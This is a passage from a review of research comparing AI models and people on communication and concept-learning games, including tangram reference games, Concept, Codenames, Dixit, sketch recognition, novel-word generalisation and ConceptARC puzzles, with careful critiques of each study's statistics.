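| None (main experiment) | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Low | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| High | 91.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues see no evidence of common ground because accuracy didn't rise steadily at any of the three settings. But it also no longer declined at any of them. One misplaced basket lowers accuracy by 8.3 points, so these few games aren't conclusive, but they suggest that the drop to 77% depends on having reasoning switched off. With a simpler prompt, accuracy still fell from 100% to 75%.

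Immediate feedback could also have helped the AI pairs in the tangram game, because it paired each description with the right answer, but neither study varied feedback separately. Role swapping is a less likely explanation, since human pairs improved whether or not they swapped. But swapping makes each player reuse the other's wording, which might matter more for a model than for a person.

The evidence that AI pairs can succeed is so far narrow. In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, Zhao and Conwell (2025) tested pairs of five earlier models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Bingham (2026) reports in *TRACE* that those pairs did not form conventions comparable to people's. Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and accuracy in the last round ranged from 8% to 63%. GPT-5.2 and Claude scored only 25% and 33%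 in their first rounds, depending on which one directed. Scores that low with ordinary baskets look more like trouble following the procedure than a difference in concepts, though the results might also mean that AI partners have to share a way of interpreting pictures.

### Similar wording without a shared history

Two copies of GPT-5 might describe a figure in the same words even if they had never interacted, so high word overlap between them doesn't prove that they agreed on anything. Wang, Mishra and colleagues tested this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (June 2026). They call agreements between two partners "conceptual pacts" and use "convention" only for the habits of a whole community.

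The team ran 45 games between copies of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and compared them with 42 recorded games between people. The board had 20 coloured tangram pieces, and players swapped roles after each success. They then created artificial pairs by combining a round from one pair with a round from another pair about the same shape, at a similar stage of the game. If partners build up their own vocabulary, real pairs should share more wording than artificial ones.

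Among people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial pairs. For GPT-5, 98% of turns contained shared wording in both cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that the copies of GPT-5 coordinated without forming pacts. GPT-5's descriptions also did not shorten much. Late in the game, it still used about 90% of its initial number of content words, while people used about 30%.

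The comparison has less power to detect pacts between models than between people. GPT-5's turns averaged 59 words or word fragments, compared with about 7 for people, and a single shared phrase was enough for a turn to count as overlapping. Overlap was already 98% for artificial AI pairs, which had never played together, so it could hardly be higher for real ones. Another measure, which tracked how much shared wording appeared over time, showed a modest difference between real and artificial AI pairs. The artificial AI pairs also described the same piece, including its colour, while the pieces described by artificial human pairs had to match only in outline. Each piece came up 1.7 times per game for GPT-5, compared with 3.9 times for people, so the copies of GPT-5 had few chances to reuse wording. The study shows that overlap alone is poor evidence of a pact, but leaves open whether GPT-5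 could form one in a longer game.

Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-5 succeeded in 860 of 905 rounds (95%) but failed more often in later ones. These failures were probably of a different kind from those behind the decline that Zeng and colleagues found. Each piece had a two-letter tag so that the matcher could name its choice, and a game ended if the director revealed the target's tag. There were 45 failures in 45 games, so most or all of them were probably violations of this rule, not misunderstandings. The failure rate rose from 3.7% in the first 20 rounds to about 8% afterwards, so GPT-5 seems to have become worse at keeping the tag secret.

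### Training a model to be brief

Long descriptions take people time and effort, but an ordinary chatbot has no comparable reason to shorten its messages. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to behave as if using words took effort. They used Gemma 3, an openly available model from Google, in simulated games with four pictures.

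On each turn, the model produced four descriptions of the target picture, and a second model tried to identify the picture from each. The team trained the first model to prefer the shortest successful description to every description that was longer or had failed. They used no examples of people shortening their descriptions over repeated rounds.

The trained model then described new tangrams to human listeners. Over the course of a game, its messages became 29% shorter and its success rate rose by 27%. It did this by dropping details and keeping words that had already worked, much as people do. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and its success rate also rose.

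The rewards for success and brevity both mattered. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, the model communicated accurately, but its messages grew by 7% during a game. When they rewarded only brevity, the messages were short, but GPT-5-mini, acting as the listener for photographs, identified the targets at close to chance level.

These results are much better than those of the mixed pairs with GPT-5, even when GPT-5 was prompted to use short analogies. One reason may be that Vaduguru and colleagues had already adjusted Gemma's image network on people's descriptions of tangrams, because the original model couldn't produce different descriptions for different figures. Gemma therefore started the game with more human-like ways of describing tangrams, which Jones and colleagues think GPT-5 lacked. The task was also easier, since listeners chose from four pictures instead of ten,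 and the model was always the speaker, so it never had to work out what a person meant by "the ice skater".

### Whether the task needs learned vision

To understand "the ice skater", a matcher has to connect the phrase with an abstract silhouette. This may not require having learned what skaters look like. In September 2026, Bingham tested a program called TRACE, whose matching step has learned nothing about pictures.

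TRACE takes the nouns, verbs and conjunctions from the director's first message, adds the words "tangram figure" and searches the web for images. It then compares seven of the results with each of the 12 tangrams. An older computer-vision method called SIFT finds distinctive points in two images and uses them to line the images up. A simple formula then scores how similar the images are, and TRACE picks the tangram with the best score.

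Bingham used messages from the first round of the games Hawkins and colleagues recorded, and compared TRACE with six image-and-caption models from the CLIP, SigLIP and OpenCLIP families.

| Matcher | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| People in the original games | 77% to 80% |
| TRACE | 44.3% |
| SigLIP, larger version | 43.0% |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 33.3% |
| CLIP and OpenCLIP, four versions | 12.7% to 26.7% |
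| Random guessing | 8.3% |

TRACE's accuracy depended on the search results. When Bingham gave it images that belonged to a different message, it scored 6.1%. The older matching method also mattered. Using CLIP or SigLIP instead to compare the same search results with the tangrams gave only 9.1%.

Bingham concludes that learned vision is not the bottleneck in this task. That holds for the matching step, but the search engine contributes a great deal. It uses links created by people and learned systems to connect the word "dancer" with pictures of dancers. The other models received no such help, and Bingham acknowledges that this makes the comparison uneven. The study also leaves out models like GPT-5, so it doesn't show how TRACE compares with the AI players in the other experiments.

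The tie with SigLIP is less precise than it appears. Bingham reports 991 trials, which would give TRACE a margin of error of about three points either way, but the reported margin is about seven, which would fit roughly 165 trials. On the reported figures, TRACE could be anywhere from 8 points worse than SigLIP to 11 points better. Bingham also chose the similarity formula and the number of search results by trying alternatives on messages from the same games, which probably raised the program's score a little.

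TRACE scored 44%, more than five times the chance level, by comparing outlines. A model with a similar score on single descriptions might only be comparing outlines too. Matching people's 77% to 80% would be more informative, because people can follow descriptions that an image search fails on, such as "guy doing a weird dance move".

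## Guessing a hidden concept from clues or sketches

In most clue games, the guesser has no list of answers and so can't work by elimination, as a matcher can in a reference game. The clue-giver has to predict what another person will infer from a few words, icons or lines, so even someone who knows a lot about penguins can give a bad clue for "penguin".

### Language models and the board game Concept

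In the board game Concept, the clue-giver places coloured markers on a board of icons, and the other players guess what the markers mean. In the rulebook's example, green markers are on "building" and "metal", and red markers are on "flag", "blue", "white" and "red". The green markers describe a metal building and the red markers describe the French flag, so the answer is the Eiffel Tower.

In *Do You Get the Hint?*, Gevers and Daelemans (2025) gave seven language models the clues that people had chosen in real games. They collected 100 games in each of four languages from the website Board Game Arena, or about 1,000 rounds per language. Each model received the final clues for a concept and could make ten guesses. After each wrong guess, the prompt listed the model's previous guesses.

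| Language | People | Range of the seven models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 27% to 35% | Llama 3.3 |
| Spanish | 95% | 22% to 31% | DeepSeek V3 |
| Dutch | 94% | 14% to 24% | GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS-120B |
| French | 94% | 14% to 21% | GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS-120B |

The models came out between September 2024 and August 2025. The two from OpenAI were GPT-4.1 mini and the openly available GPT-OSS-120B rather than GPT-5, so the scores don't show what the strongest models of that period could do.

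The English scores of 92% for people and 35% for the best model also exaggerate the gap, because people could guess as often as they liked. They solved 63% of rounds within ten guesses, which puts the best model 28 points behind instead of 57. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the models saw all the final clues before their first guess, while people saw them appear gradually. On the other hand, the clue-giver had often added clues in response to a person's mistakes, and the model may have made different ones.

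Models often repeated an answer that the prompt already listed as wrong. They also ignored the main clue, for example by naming things that weren't buildings when the first clue was "building". Gevers and Daelemans conclude that models get stuck on a wrong idea while people revise it, and the repeated answers support this.

Their other evidence for it is weaker. They report that success correlated negatively with the number of guesses, strongly for models (−0.68 to −0.74) and weakly for people (−0.14). But a model that never found the answer normally used all ten guesses, so the limit produces much of the models' correlation. When both people and a model solved a round, the model needed fewer guesses, but it had also started with the complete clues.

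A second version of the test revealed the clues step by step and included people's wrong guesses. The English scores fell to between 21% and 31%, which Gevers and Daelemans interpret as difficulty with the clue-giver's intentions. However, the models also got only as many guesses as the human players had made at each step. If a person solved a round on the third guess, the model got three guesses instead of ten. A test that isolates the effect of the gradual clues would have to keep the number of guesses the same.

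Gevers and Daelemans had expected people and models to struggle with the same concepts. The correlation between human and model success was only 0.14 for GPT-OSS-120B, the highest of the seven, and 0.05 for Llama 4 Maverick. But it could never have been high, because people almost always succeeded. GPT-OSS-120B solved 27.9% of the English rounds and people solved 91.8%. If the model had solved no round that people missed, the correlation across rounds would still have been only

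√[(0.279 × 0.082) / (0.918 × 0.721)] = 0.19

By the same arithmetic, a correlation of 0.14 means that GPT-OSS-120B solved about 30% of the rounds that people solved and about 7% of those they missed, so it did worse on the rounds that were hard for people. The correlations between models were also very low, but this limit doesn't explain them, because two models that each solve a third of the rounds could solve the same ones. Different models apparently succeeded on different concepts.

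The type of concept made a large difference too. In English rounds with complete clues, the models found 39% to 59% of the animals but only 6% to 23% of the expressions and quotations. People found 98% and 86%, respectively. Part of the difference between categories may be technical, because most of the models could produce only ten tokens (words or word fragments) per answer, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. Ten tokens is enough for "penguin" but perhaps not for a proverb, especially in French or Dutch.

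People saw the icons, while the models received the words that the rulebook lists for each one, such as "Location, Country, Flag". The models therefore didn't have to recognise the pictures, but the words also narrowed what each picture could mean. For example, a clue-giver might use an icon for its shape, which the words leave out. The scores therefore measure how well models combine verbal clues, and a multimodal model looking at the board might do better or worse.

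### The people in the game logs

The human score has its own biases. Gevers and Daelemans kept only finished games, so the logs leave out groups that gave up partway. The players also chose to play Concept in their free time, and some may have played often enough to remember many of its 990 concepts. Gevers and Daelemans consider this effect negligible because there are so many concepts. They removed the player IDs, however, so other researchers can't compare beginners with regular players in the published logs.

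Gevers and Daelemans report that the original logs also included 72 English rounds, about 6% of the rounds, in which somebody guessed the concept before the clue-giver gave any clues. With 990 possible concepts, this should almost never happen by luck. Some players probably had information that the logs don't record, such as hints in a chat. Gevers and Daelemans excluded these rounds, but such hints may have helped players in other rounds too.

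Supervised games avoid this problem but usually involve fewer people. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a code-guessing game, and one of the researchers watched every human game to prevent cheating. Language models did worse than the non-expert human players, though the researchers don't claim that these players were representative.

### Same strategy, different associations

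In Codenames, a spymaster gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to several words on a board. A wrong guess ends the turn, and choosing the "assassin" word loses the game immediately (*Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, 2025). A player may guess wrong because of a poor strategy or unusual associations. *Strategy and structure in Codenames* (Prescott, Mills and Phillips, 2025) compared how people and GPT-4 play the game.

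Prescott and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 both relied on judging how closely pairs of words were related, but played differently because they represented the concepts differently. Unlike GPT-4, human spymasters also adapted to the game's specific structure.

Comparing how often a person and a model win doesn't show whether they differ in strategy or in associations, because either could change the result. A study also has to measure the associations separately. For example, the person and the model could first rate how related three words are to the clue "wave", from 1 to 7, and then each choose two of the words.

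| Word on the board | Person's rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 6 | 5 |
| Hand | 5 | 2 |
| Radio | 3 | 6 |

If the person picks "beach" and "hand" and the model picks "radio" and "beach", their answers differ, but both followed the same strategy of choosing the two words they rated highest. If the model instead picks "hand" despite rating it 2, something other than relatedness must be affecting its choice. Over many boards, a researcher can check whether a player's ratings predict that player's choices, and whether they do so better than another player's ratings.

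*Playing Codenames with Language Graphs and Word Embeddings* (2021) gives an example of an association that people don't share. A program using word2vec, an older method for learning embeddings from text, gave the clue "duke" for "slug", perhaps because people say both "duke it out" and "slug it out". A guesser using the same embeddings got it right, but a person would probably have missed it. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that players based on word embeddings do badly with partners that use a different approach. GPT-5 showed the same pattern with tangrams, doing much better with a copy of itself than with people.

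People also differ in their associations. *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet* points out that what researchers call fun may not be fun for kindergartners. A model could match one group of players well and another badly.

### Giving clues to people

Dixit tests the clue-giver's predictions more directly. The clue-giver, called the storyteller, chooses a surreal picture and gives a clue to it, and each other player adds a picture that might also fit. The other players then vote for the picture they think is the storyteller's. The storyteller scores only if some, but not all, of them guess correctly.

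*Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) compared people's clues from recorded games with models' clues for the same pictures. One person's clue was "Let it go", after the song from *Frozen*, and three of the four other players found the picture. For the same picture, Gemma 3 gave "Lost in wintry contemplation". Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6V gave "A woman in a long blue cloak", which fitted only that picture.

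Five of the researchers rated 150 clues without knowing who or what had produced them. The table shows the average ratings on two scales from 1 to 3.

| Source of the clue | How specific (2 is balanced, 3 is too specific) | Cultural knowledge needed (1 is none, 3 is specialised) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.93 | 1.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.01 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.75 | 1.12 |

Kommers and colleagues conclude that models are too specific, but in these ratings only Qwen was too specific. Both models avoided cultural references, although their prompt asked for figurative or abstract language.

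Part of that difference may arise because people picked a card from their hand, often with a clue already in mind, whereas the models had to describe a card they hadn't chosen. For example, someone may have played the picture of the woman in the cloak because it reminded them of *Frozen*. Asking people to write clues for assigned cards would show how much this matters.

The researchers used ratings because the game's own scoring rewards meaningless clues. Suppose each of four players votes at random among the four cards that aren't their own. The chance that some but not all of them are right is

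1 − (3/4)⁴ − (1/4)⁴ = 0.68

so a storyteller who gave random words as clues could still win about two thirds of the rounds.

### Drawing and recognising sketches

Iconary, which Christopher Clark and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a version of Pictionary in which the drawer builds a picture from icons and can change it to help the guesser. According to Gevers and Daelemans, models based on Google's T5 language model guessed better than they drew and had the most difficulty with words outside their vocabulary. Drawing is the harder role, much like the spymaster's, because the drawer must decide which features the guesser will need.

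*Relative Drawing Identification Complexity is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models* (Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025) studied only the guessing side, and measured how simple a sketch can be before a model stops recognising it. It used about 50 sketches of each of 20 concepts from *Quick, Draw!*, an online Google game in which people had 20 seconds to draw something while a neural network tried to recognise it. The study included only sketches that the network had recognised correctly.

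A program then simplified each sketch by replacing its curves with fewer and fewer straight segments. One sketch of a car went from 48 segments to 7. Six models, all from 2024 or earlier, tried to name the simplified sketches, given either as images or as coordinates in drawing code. For each model and concept, the "teaching size" was the number of segments in the simplest sketch that the model named correctly in at least 25 of 50 attempts.

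Teaching size is the number of segments in a drawing, not the number of pen strokes. Somebody can draw a circle in one stroke, but the circle needs several segments to look round. The program also never removed a whole stroke, so a cat with six separately drawn whiskers always kept at least six segments.

Images worked much better than coordinates. Together, the models recognised all 20 concepts from images but only 12 from coordinates. The average teaching size was 6.7 segments for images and 11.5 for coordinates. Freitas and colleagues still found that concepts tended to keep their order of difficulty. A house, for example, usually needed fewer segments than a cat in both formats.

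They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation. The printed values seem to treat tied concepts as if one came before the other, so the last column gives values recalculated with ties counted as ties.

| Model | Concepts compared | Printed correlation | Correlation allowing for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
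| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pixtral Large | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pixtral's perfect correlation is based on only two concepts, house and cat, which would be in the same order half the time by chance. The two models with the most concepts have modest correlations. Accuracy on all 20 concepts is better evidence, and its correlation between images and coordinates ranged from 0.21 to 0.67, depending on the model. Concepts that are easier in one format tend to be easier in the other, but the order of difficulty differs considerably between formats.

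Some of this similarity may come from default guesses. The models often answered "house" or "cat" when the sketch showed something else. When sketches were given as coordinates, the rate of such wrong answers correlated at 0.91 with how common the word is in books. A model that answers "house" whenever it is unsure will appear to recognise a house from very few lines, in either format. Freitas and colleagues controlled for word frequency and got similar rank correlations. A more direct check would control for how often each model answers "house" for sketches of other things.

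Freitas and colleagues didn't ask people to name the simplified sketches, so their results can't show whether people find the same concepts easy. *SEVA* (2023) does include human recognition. It uses about 90,000 sketches by people and machines, at several levels of detail, to test how often vision models are right and how closely the models' responses match people's. Its sketches differ from those Freitas and colleagues used, so the two sets of results can't be combined. A newer benchmark, *SEA* (2026), scores sketches on how recognisable they are given their simplicity, and its scores agree with human judgments. It also reports that multimodal models have systematic trouble reasoning about the individual elements of a sketch.

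### Scoring free guesses

Studies of free guesses differ in which answers they accept. Freitas and colleagues accepted "police car" for "car", because a police car is a kind of car. Gevers and Daelemans required the exact concept, so they counted synonyms as wrong. Exact matching is easy to repeat, but it gives a near miss, such as "kitten" for "cat", the same zero as an unrelated answer, such as "envelope". Reporting both a strict and a lenient score would show how many failures are near misses, provided the judges don't know which answers came from a model.

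The number of attempts can matter even more. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tests models on Taboo, in which the clue-giver describes a word without using certain forbidden words. When the small model Gemma 3 4B guessed from human descriptions, its accuracy was 0% on the first guess and 30% within ten guesses, though both figures are rough because the test had only ten cards. The fairest way to compare people and models is to give both the same number of guesses and report the score after each one.

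Free guesses also produce a wide range of wrong answers, which multiple-choice games can't. The flag in the Eiffel Tower example has the same colours as the American flag, so some people might first guess a building in New York. If a model made the same mistake, this would suggest it combined the clues as those people did. Gevers and Daelemans recorded people's wrong guesses but didn't compare them with the models' guesses one by one. Since each set of clues comes from a single game, a good comparison would need many more people to guess from the same clues.

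## Deciding whether a changed object keeps its new name

In a clue game, players can use everything they know about penguins or the Eiffel Tower. Child psychologists use a game in which most of that knowledge doesn't help. An adult shows a child an object, calls it a "dax", and asks whether altered copies are daxes too. The child has never seen the object or heard the word before, so the answers show what the child took the word to mean.

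Suppose that the dax is a red cube.

| Is a blue cube a dax? | Is a red ball a dax? | What the learner may have taken "dax" to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Anything with that shape |
| No | Yes | Anything with that colour |
| No | No | Only red cubes, or only this one |
| Yes | Yes | Almost anything (or the learner just says yes) |

Two answers can't settle the meaning, as with the linguist and the rabbit, but each further change rules out some of the possibilities.

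*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reviews what psychologists have learned from such tests. Children can link a new word to an object after hearing it once or twice, which is called fast mapping. Both children and adults usually extend the word to things of the same shape, even if the colour, texture or size differs. Children also tend to assume that each thing has only one name, so they attach a new word to an object they can't already name. Psychologists call this mutual exclusivity.

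An AI model has seen the word "dog" with a huge number of dogs, so a new word for a new object is a better test of how it generalises. The model may still rely on memory, though. "Dax" is common in this research, and a model may have read that people extend such names to objects of a similar shape. The sound of an invented word can also suggest a shape, as "bouba" does.

### Shape or colour

*The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a Gemini model and a Claude model on a simple version of the game. Each model received toy geometric objects either as photographs or as descriptions, such as "a red cube". The photographs were new, so the models could not have seen them in training.

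In the first task, three objects with the same shape and colour shared a nonsense name, and the model decided whether the name also applied to objects that matched them only in shape or only in colour. The second task used two names. If a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", a model that calls a yellow cube a "dax" is matching by shape. The third task was an odd-one-out game without names, in which one object differed from the rest in shape and another in colour.

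The models generally favoured shape, and in both naming tasks they did so more strongly with photographs than with descriptions. In the odd-one-out game, only Gemini showed this difference. Claude and GPT-4o seemed to favour shape more with descriptions, though this reversal was statistically significant only for Claude.

The strength of a model's preference for shape also depended partly on how the descriptions were worded. Models went by shape more often after reading "an object that has shape cube and color red" than when the color came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models treat whatever comes first as more important, because people writing a description tend to mention what is relevant. A photograph shows every feature at once, so it doesn't indicate which ones are relevant.

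The score is the share of choices that follow shape minus the share that follow colour. In the one-name task, a model that accepts every altered object and a model that rejects them all both score zero, although these are opposite ways of understanding a word. When Allen and colleagues varied the word order in that task, Claude and GPT-4o rejected every altered object, so their scores of zero don't mean that they gave shape and colour equal weight.

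### Ninety objects and their altered copies

Tür and colleagues used a much wider range of objects and changed them gradually. They had an image generator draw 90 objects. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair or a humpback whale. Thirty combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster, or a lion and the texture of feathers. The other thirty resembled nothing real, and the generator drew them from descriptions like "lopsided hourglass with one chamber partially collapsed inward". They gave every object an invented name, even the familiar ones, so they called the chair a "blomwich".

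They then altered each object in 11 ways, with up to 20 levels of each change, for a total of 19,176 images.

| Change | What happens as the level rises | Effect on the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Removing parts | Another part disappears at each level | Very large |
| Adding parts | Another limb or part appears at each level | Large |
| Deforming the shape | The outline twists, melts or breaks | Large |
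| Cruder drawing style | A realistic picture turns into a few smears and then a blank page | Large |
| New texture | The surface gradually turns into, for example, slime | Smaller, and mainly in GPT-4o mini and Molmo-2 |
| New background | A scene such as a pub fades in behind the object | Almost none |
| Colour, noise, size, pixelation or compression | The image changes but the object's structure does not | Almost none, except that Molmo-2 reacted to colour |

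The same level isn't equivalent across types of change. Level 10 of the texture change is an even blend of the old and new surfaces, whereas level 10 of the style change is a crude drawing in two or three colours. The finding that parts matter more than texture therefore depends partly on how large the steps were. This is less of a problem when comparing people with models, because both saw the same images.

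The images also contain mistakes. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each edit and trigger another attempt if the change wasn't visible or something else had changed too. When they checked 100 steps by hand, they still found 18 faulty ones. In some, the generator removed one part but added another elsewhere.

### Three ways of asking

The team tested three small open models (Qwen2-VL, Idefics-3 and Molmo-2), GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None was among the strongest models available when the study appeared in June 2026.

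In the naming test, the model saw the original object with its invented name, four similar-looking pictures with one-word captions, and then the altered object with a blank to fill in. The second test used the same pictures but measured how probable the model found the invented name as the last caption. Every name had exactly three tokens, so the score was

score = [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + log P(token 3)] / 3

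where each probability takes the pictures and the earlier tokens into account. This was possible only with the open models.

In the rating test, the model saw only the original object with its name and one altered copy. It rated its agreement that both images could have that name, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

In the naming test, models used the invented names most for novel objects and least for familiar ones. Tür and colleagues compare this to mutual exclusivity in children and conclude that models struggle to learn a name that conflicts with what they already know. But the prompt asked for the word that best described the image, and "chair" describes a chair well. A model could have learned "blomwich" and still preferred the ordinary word. In the rating test, models accepted invented names about as readily for familiar objects as for novel ones, which fits this reading.

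The naming and rating tests often gave different results for the same model. The correlation between the two tests was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.29 to 0.45 for the other four models. GPT-4o mini had the lowest correlation, yet its ratings were the closest to people's. If the study had compared people and models on naming instead, GPT-4o mini might not have ranked as the most human-like.

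### Where people and models part

Thirty native English speakers each rated 80 pairs of images, and each of the 800 pairs was rated by three people. The average of three ratings had a reliability of 0.80. This implies a reliability of about 0.57 for one person's rating, so people disagreed quite a lot about individual pairs.

Overall, the correlation between each model's ratings and people's ranged from 0.74 (Idefics-3) to 0.92 (GPT-4o mini). For both people and models, adding or removing parts lowered the ratings fastest, followed by deforming the shape and making the style cruder.

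Those correlations are based on 56 averages, one for each of eight levels of seven kinds of change, and each average covers about 14 image pairs. The correlations show that model and human ratings respond similarly to more or less of a given change, but the ratings could still differ on many individual objects. Correlations within one kind of change are based on just eight averages and vary widely. GPT-4o mini's correlation with people was above 0.7 for six of the seven kinds but 0.25 for backgrounds, and Idefics-3's was −0.52 for colour. These low values are probably uninformative, because new colours and backgrounds hardly affected the ratings, and the order of eight nearly equal averages is mostly noise.

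The main difference was that most models accepted more change than people did. When parts were removed or the shape was deformed, people's average rating had dropped below 3 ("somewhat disagree") by level 10, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. Tür and colleagues conclude that the models extend new names too far.

By the last level, people also rated novel objects two points lower on average than familiar ones, while the models hardly distinguished between them. Tür and colleagues relate this to psychological essentialism, the theory that people think of a category as having a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. A whale that has lost its fins is still a whale, but people don't know what makes a novel object, such as a blob with six curly prongs, the thing it is.

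A simpler explanation may be that the novel objects changed more than the others at the same level. Tür and colleagues mention that novel objects were the easiest for the image generator to alter and familiar ones the hardest, perhaps because it tended to preserve objects it had learned. If so, people were right to rate the novel objects lower, and the models did worse than it seemed, because they gave similar ratings despite the larger changes.

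### What a rating means

A right-or-wrong score would have hidden most of these differences. Two players who both accept a dax with one leg missing and both reject a teapot would get the same perfect score, even if one stops calling the object a dax after it loses two legs and the other only after it loses ten. Graded ratings show roughly when each player stops using the name, and the researchers don't have to decide which answers are right for the cases in between.

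People and models may use the rating scale differently. A rank correlation can't show this, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. If a person rates three altered objects 7, 5 and 2 and a model rates them 7, 6 and 5, the correlation is 1. The model's 5 might mean that it accepts the new name for the last object, or the model might just avoid low numbers.

Ratings of pairs of completely unrelated objects help separate these explanations. Tür and colleagues showed each person five such pairs as attention checks, and everyone answered "disagree" or "strongly disagree". They also gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 such pairs. It answered 3 most often, and 6 in 30% of cases.

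Suppose that 3 is simply how Qwen2-VL expresses a firm no. Its ratings from 3 to 7 could then be stretched to cover the whole scale:

adjusted rating = 1 + (rating − 3) × 6/4

A 4 becomes 2.5, a 5 becomes 4 and a 6 becomes 5.5. After this adjustment, a rating of 4 at level 10 would be in line with people's ratings, but a 6 would still mean that the model accepted an object most people reject. The adjustment also can't explain why Qwen2-VL gave a 6 to so many unrelated pairs. The models rated objects between 1 and 2 after the objects lost many of their parts, so they don't avoid the bottom of the scale altogether. Some of the over-extension is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

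The next step is to include unrelated pairs in the test for people and every model, and compare each player's ratings of the other pairs with their ratings of the unrelated ones. Adding a yes-or-no question would show which ratings mean that the player accepts the name.

### Recognising an object by its overall shape

A model might also keep using a name because it doesn't detect that the object has changed. Qwen2-VL gave most of its sixes for unrelated objects when the second picture showed a novel object, which had no ordinary name to tell it apart from the first.

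Other evidence suggests that multimodal models have trouble with shapes they can't name. University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes models that have difficulty identifying geometric shapes or separating two overlapping ones, and compares them to rare patients who have similar difficulty but can still recognise real-world objects. One suggested reason is that training captions often name objects but seldom describe the size, shape and position of lines. Asking a model to list the differences between the two pictures before it rates them would show whether it had seen the change.

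Preferring to name objects by shape is therefore separate from being good at recognising shapes, and older image classifiers were weak in both respects. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested the classifier VGG-19 on silhouettes of 40 objects, each filled with the surface texture of a different object. The classifier's first answer matched the silhouette for only five of them. It relied more on shape for manufactured objects and more on texture for animals. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) reached a similar conclusion using pictures in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

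Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger comparison in *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they compared people with more than 200 neural networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were plain black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur. Others filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but lost its overall outline.

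People consistently beat the networks when an object could be identified only by its silhouette, and no network fully reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. The science magazine Spektrum mentions that AI sometimes mistook altered pictures for crossword puzzles.

Südostschweiz describes the networks as modern image-recognition programs with widely varying designs and training. This description doesn't show whether any were multimodal models that can also hold a conversation, so the result shouldn't be applied to systems like GPT-5 without a separate test.

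The result also seems to conflict with Athreya and Malladi's silhouette task, where most models beat people. The studies used different pictures and may have given people different amounts of time to look. Testing the same models on both sets of silhouettes, and giving people the same viewing time for each, would show whether either difference matters.

Researchers also disagree about why the networks have this weakness. In *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which process an image in one pass through layers of local filters, will keep relying on texture no matter how much data they get. On this view, only new designs that relate distant parts of an image will solve the problem.

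Part of the dispute is about measurement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier work set shape and texture against each other. Such a test shows which cue has more influence, but a network could shift towards shape merely by getting worse at recognising textures. Silhouettes avoid that problem but leave out much of an object's shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that inner contours and shading also convey shape, especially when an object is seen from an unusual angle.

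## Inferring the rule behind a set of grid puzzles

In a rule-induction puzzle, the player sees pairs of coloured grids, before and after the same kind of change, and has to change a new grid in the same way. There is no new word like "dax" to learn. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced these puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. A grid can have up to 30 squares on each side and ten colours. An answer counts only if every square is right, so lucky guesses are rare.

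Someone can solve an ARC puzzle that involves counting without actually counting. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) therefore wrote simpler puzzles for *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, each built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" or "count". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids.

The puzzles in a group differ a lot. In one puzzle about sameness, the answer keeps only objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps only lines with the same orientation. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the answer keeps both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they aren't. A trick that works on one puzzle will probably fail on the others, so a solver that gets most of a group right is likely to have the concept.

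### One puzzle and two rules

In the ConceptARC puzzle about the middle of a row, the input is a line of coloured squares and the answer is a single square. One participant described the rule as "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input."

Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as numbers, gave a rule that began "Find all values that appear with the minimum frequency". The next steps were to sort those values and take the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. The rule is odd, but it fits all the examples in the puzzle and also gave the right answer. These invented rows show how such a rule can give the right answer.

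| Row | As numbers | Middle colour | Answer from Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
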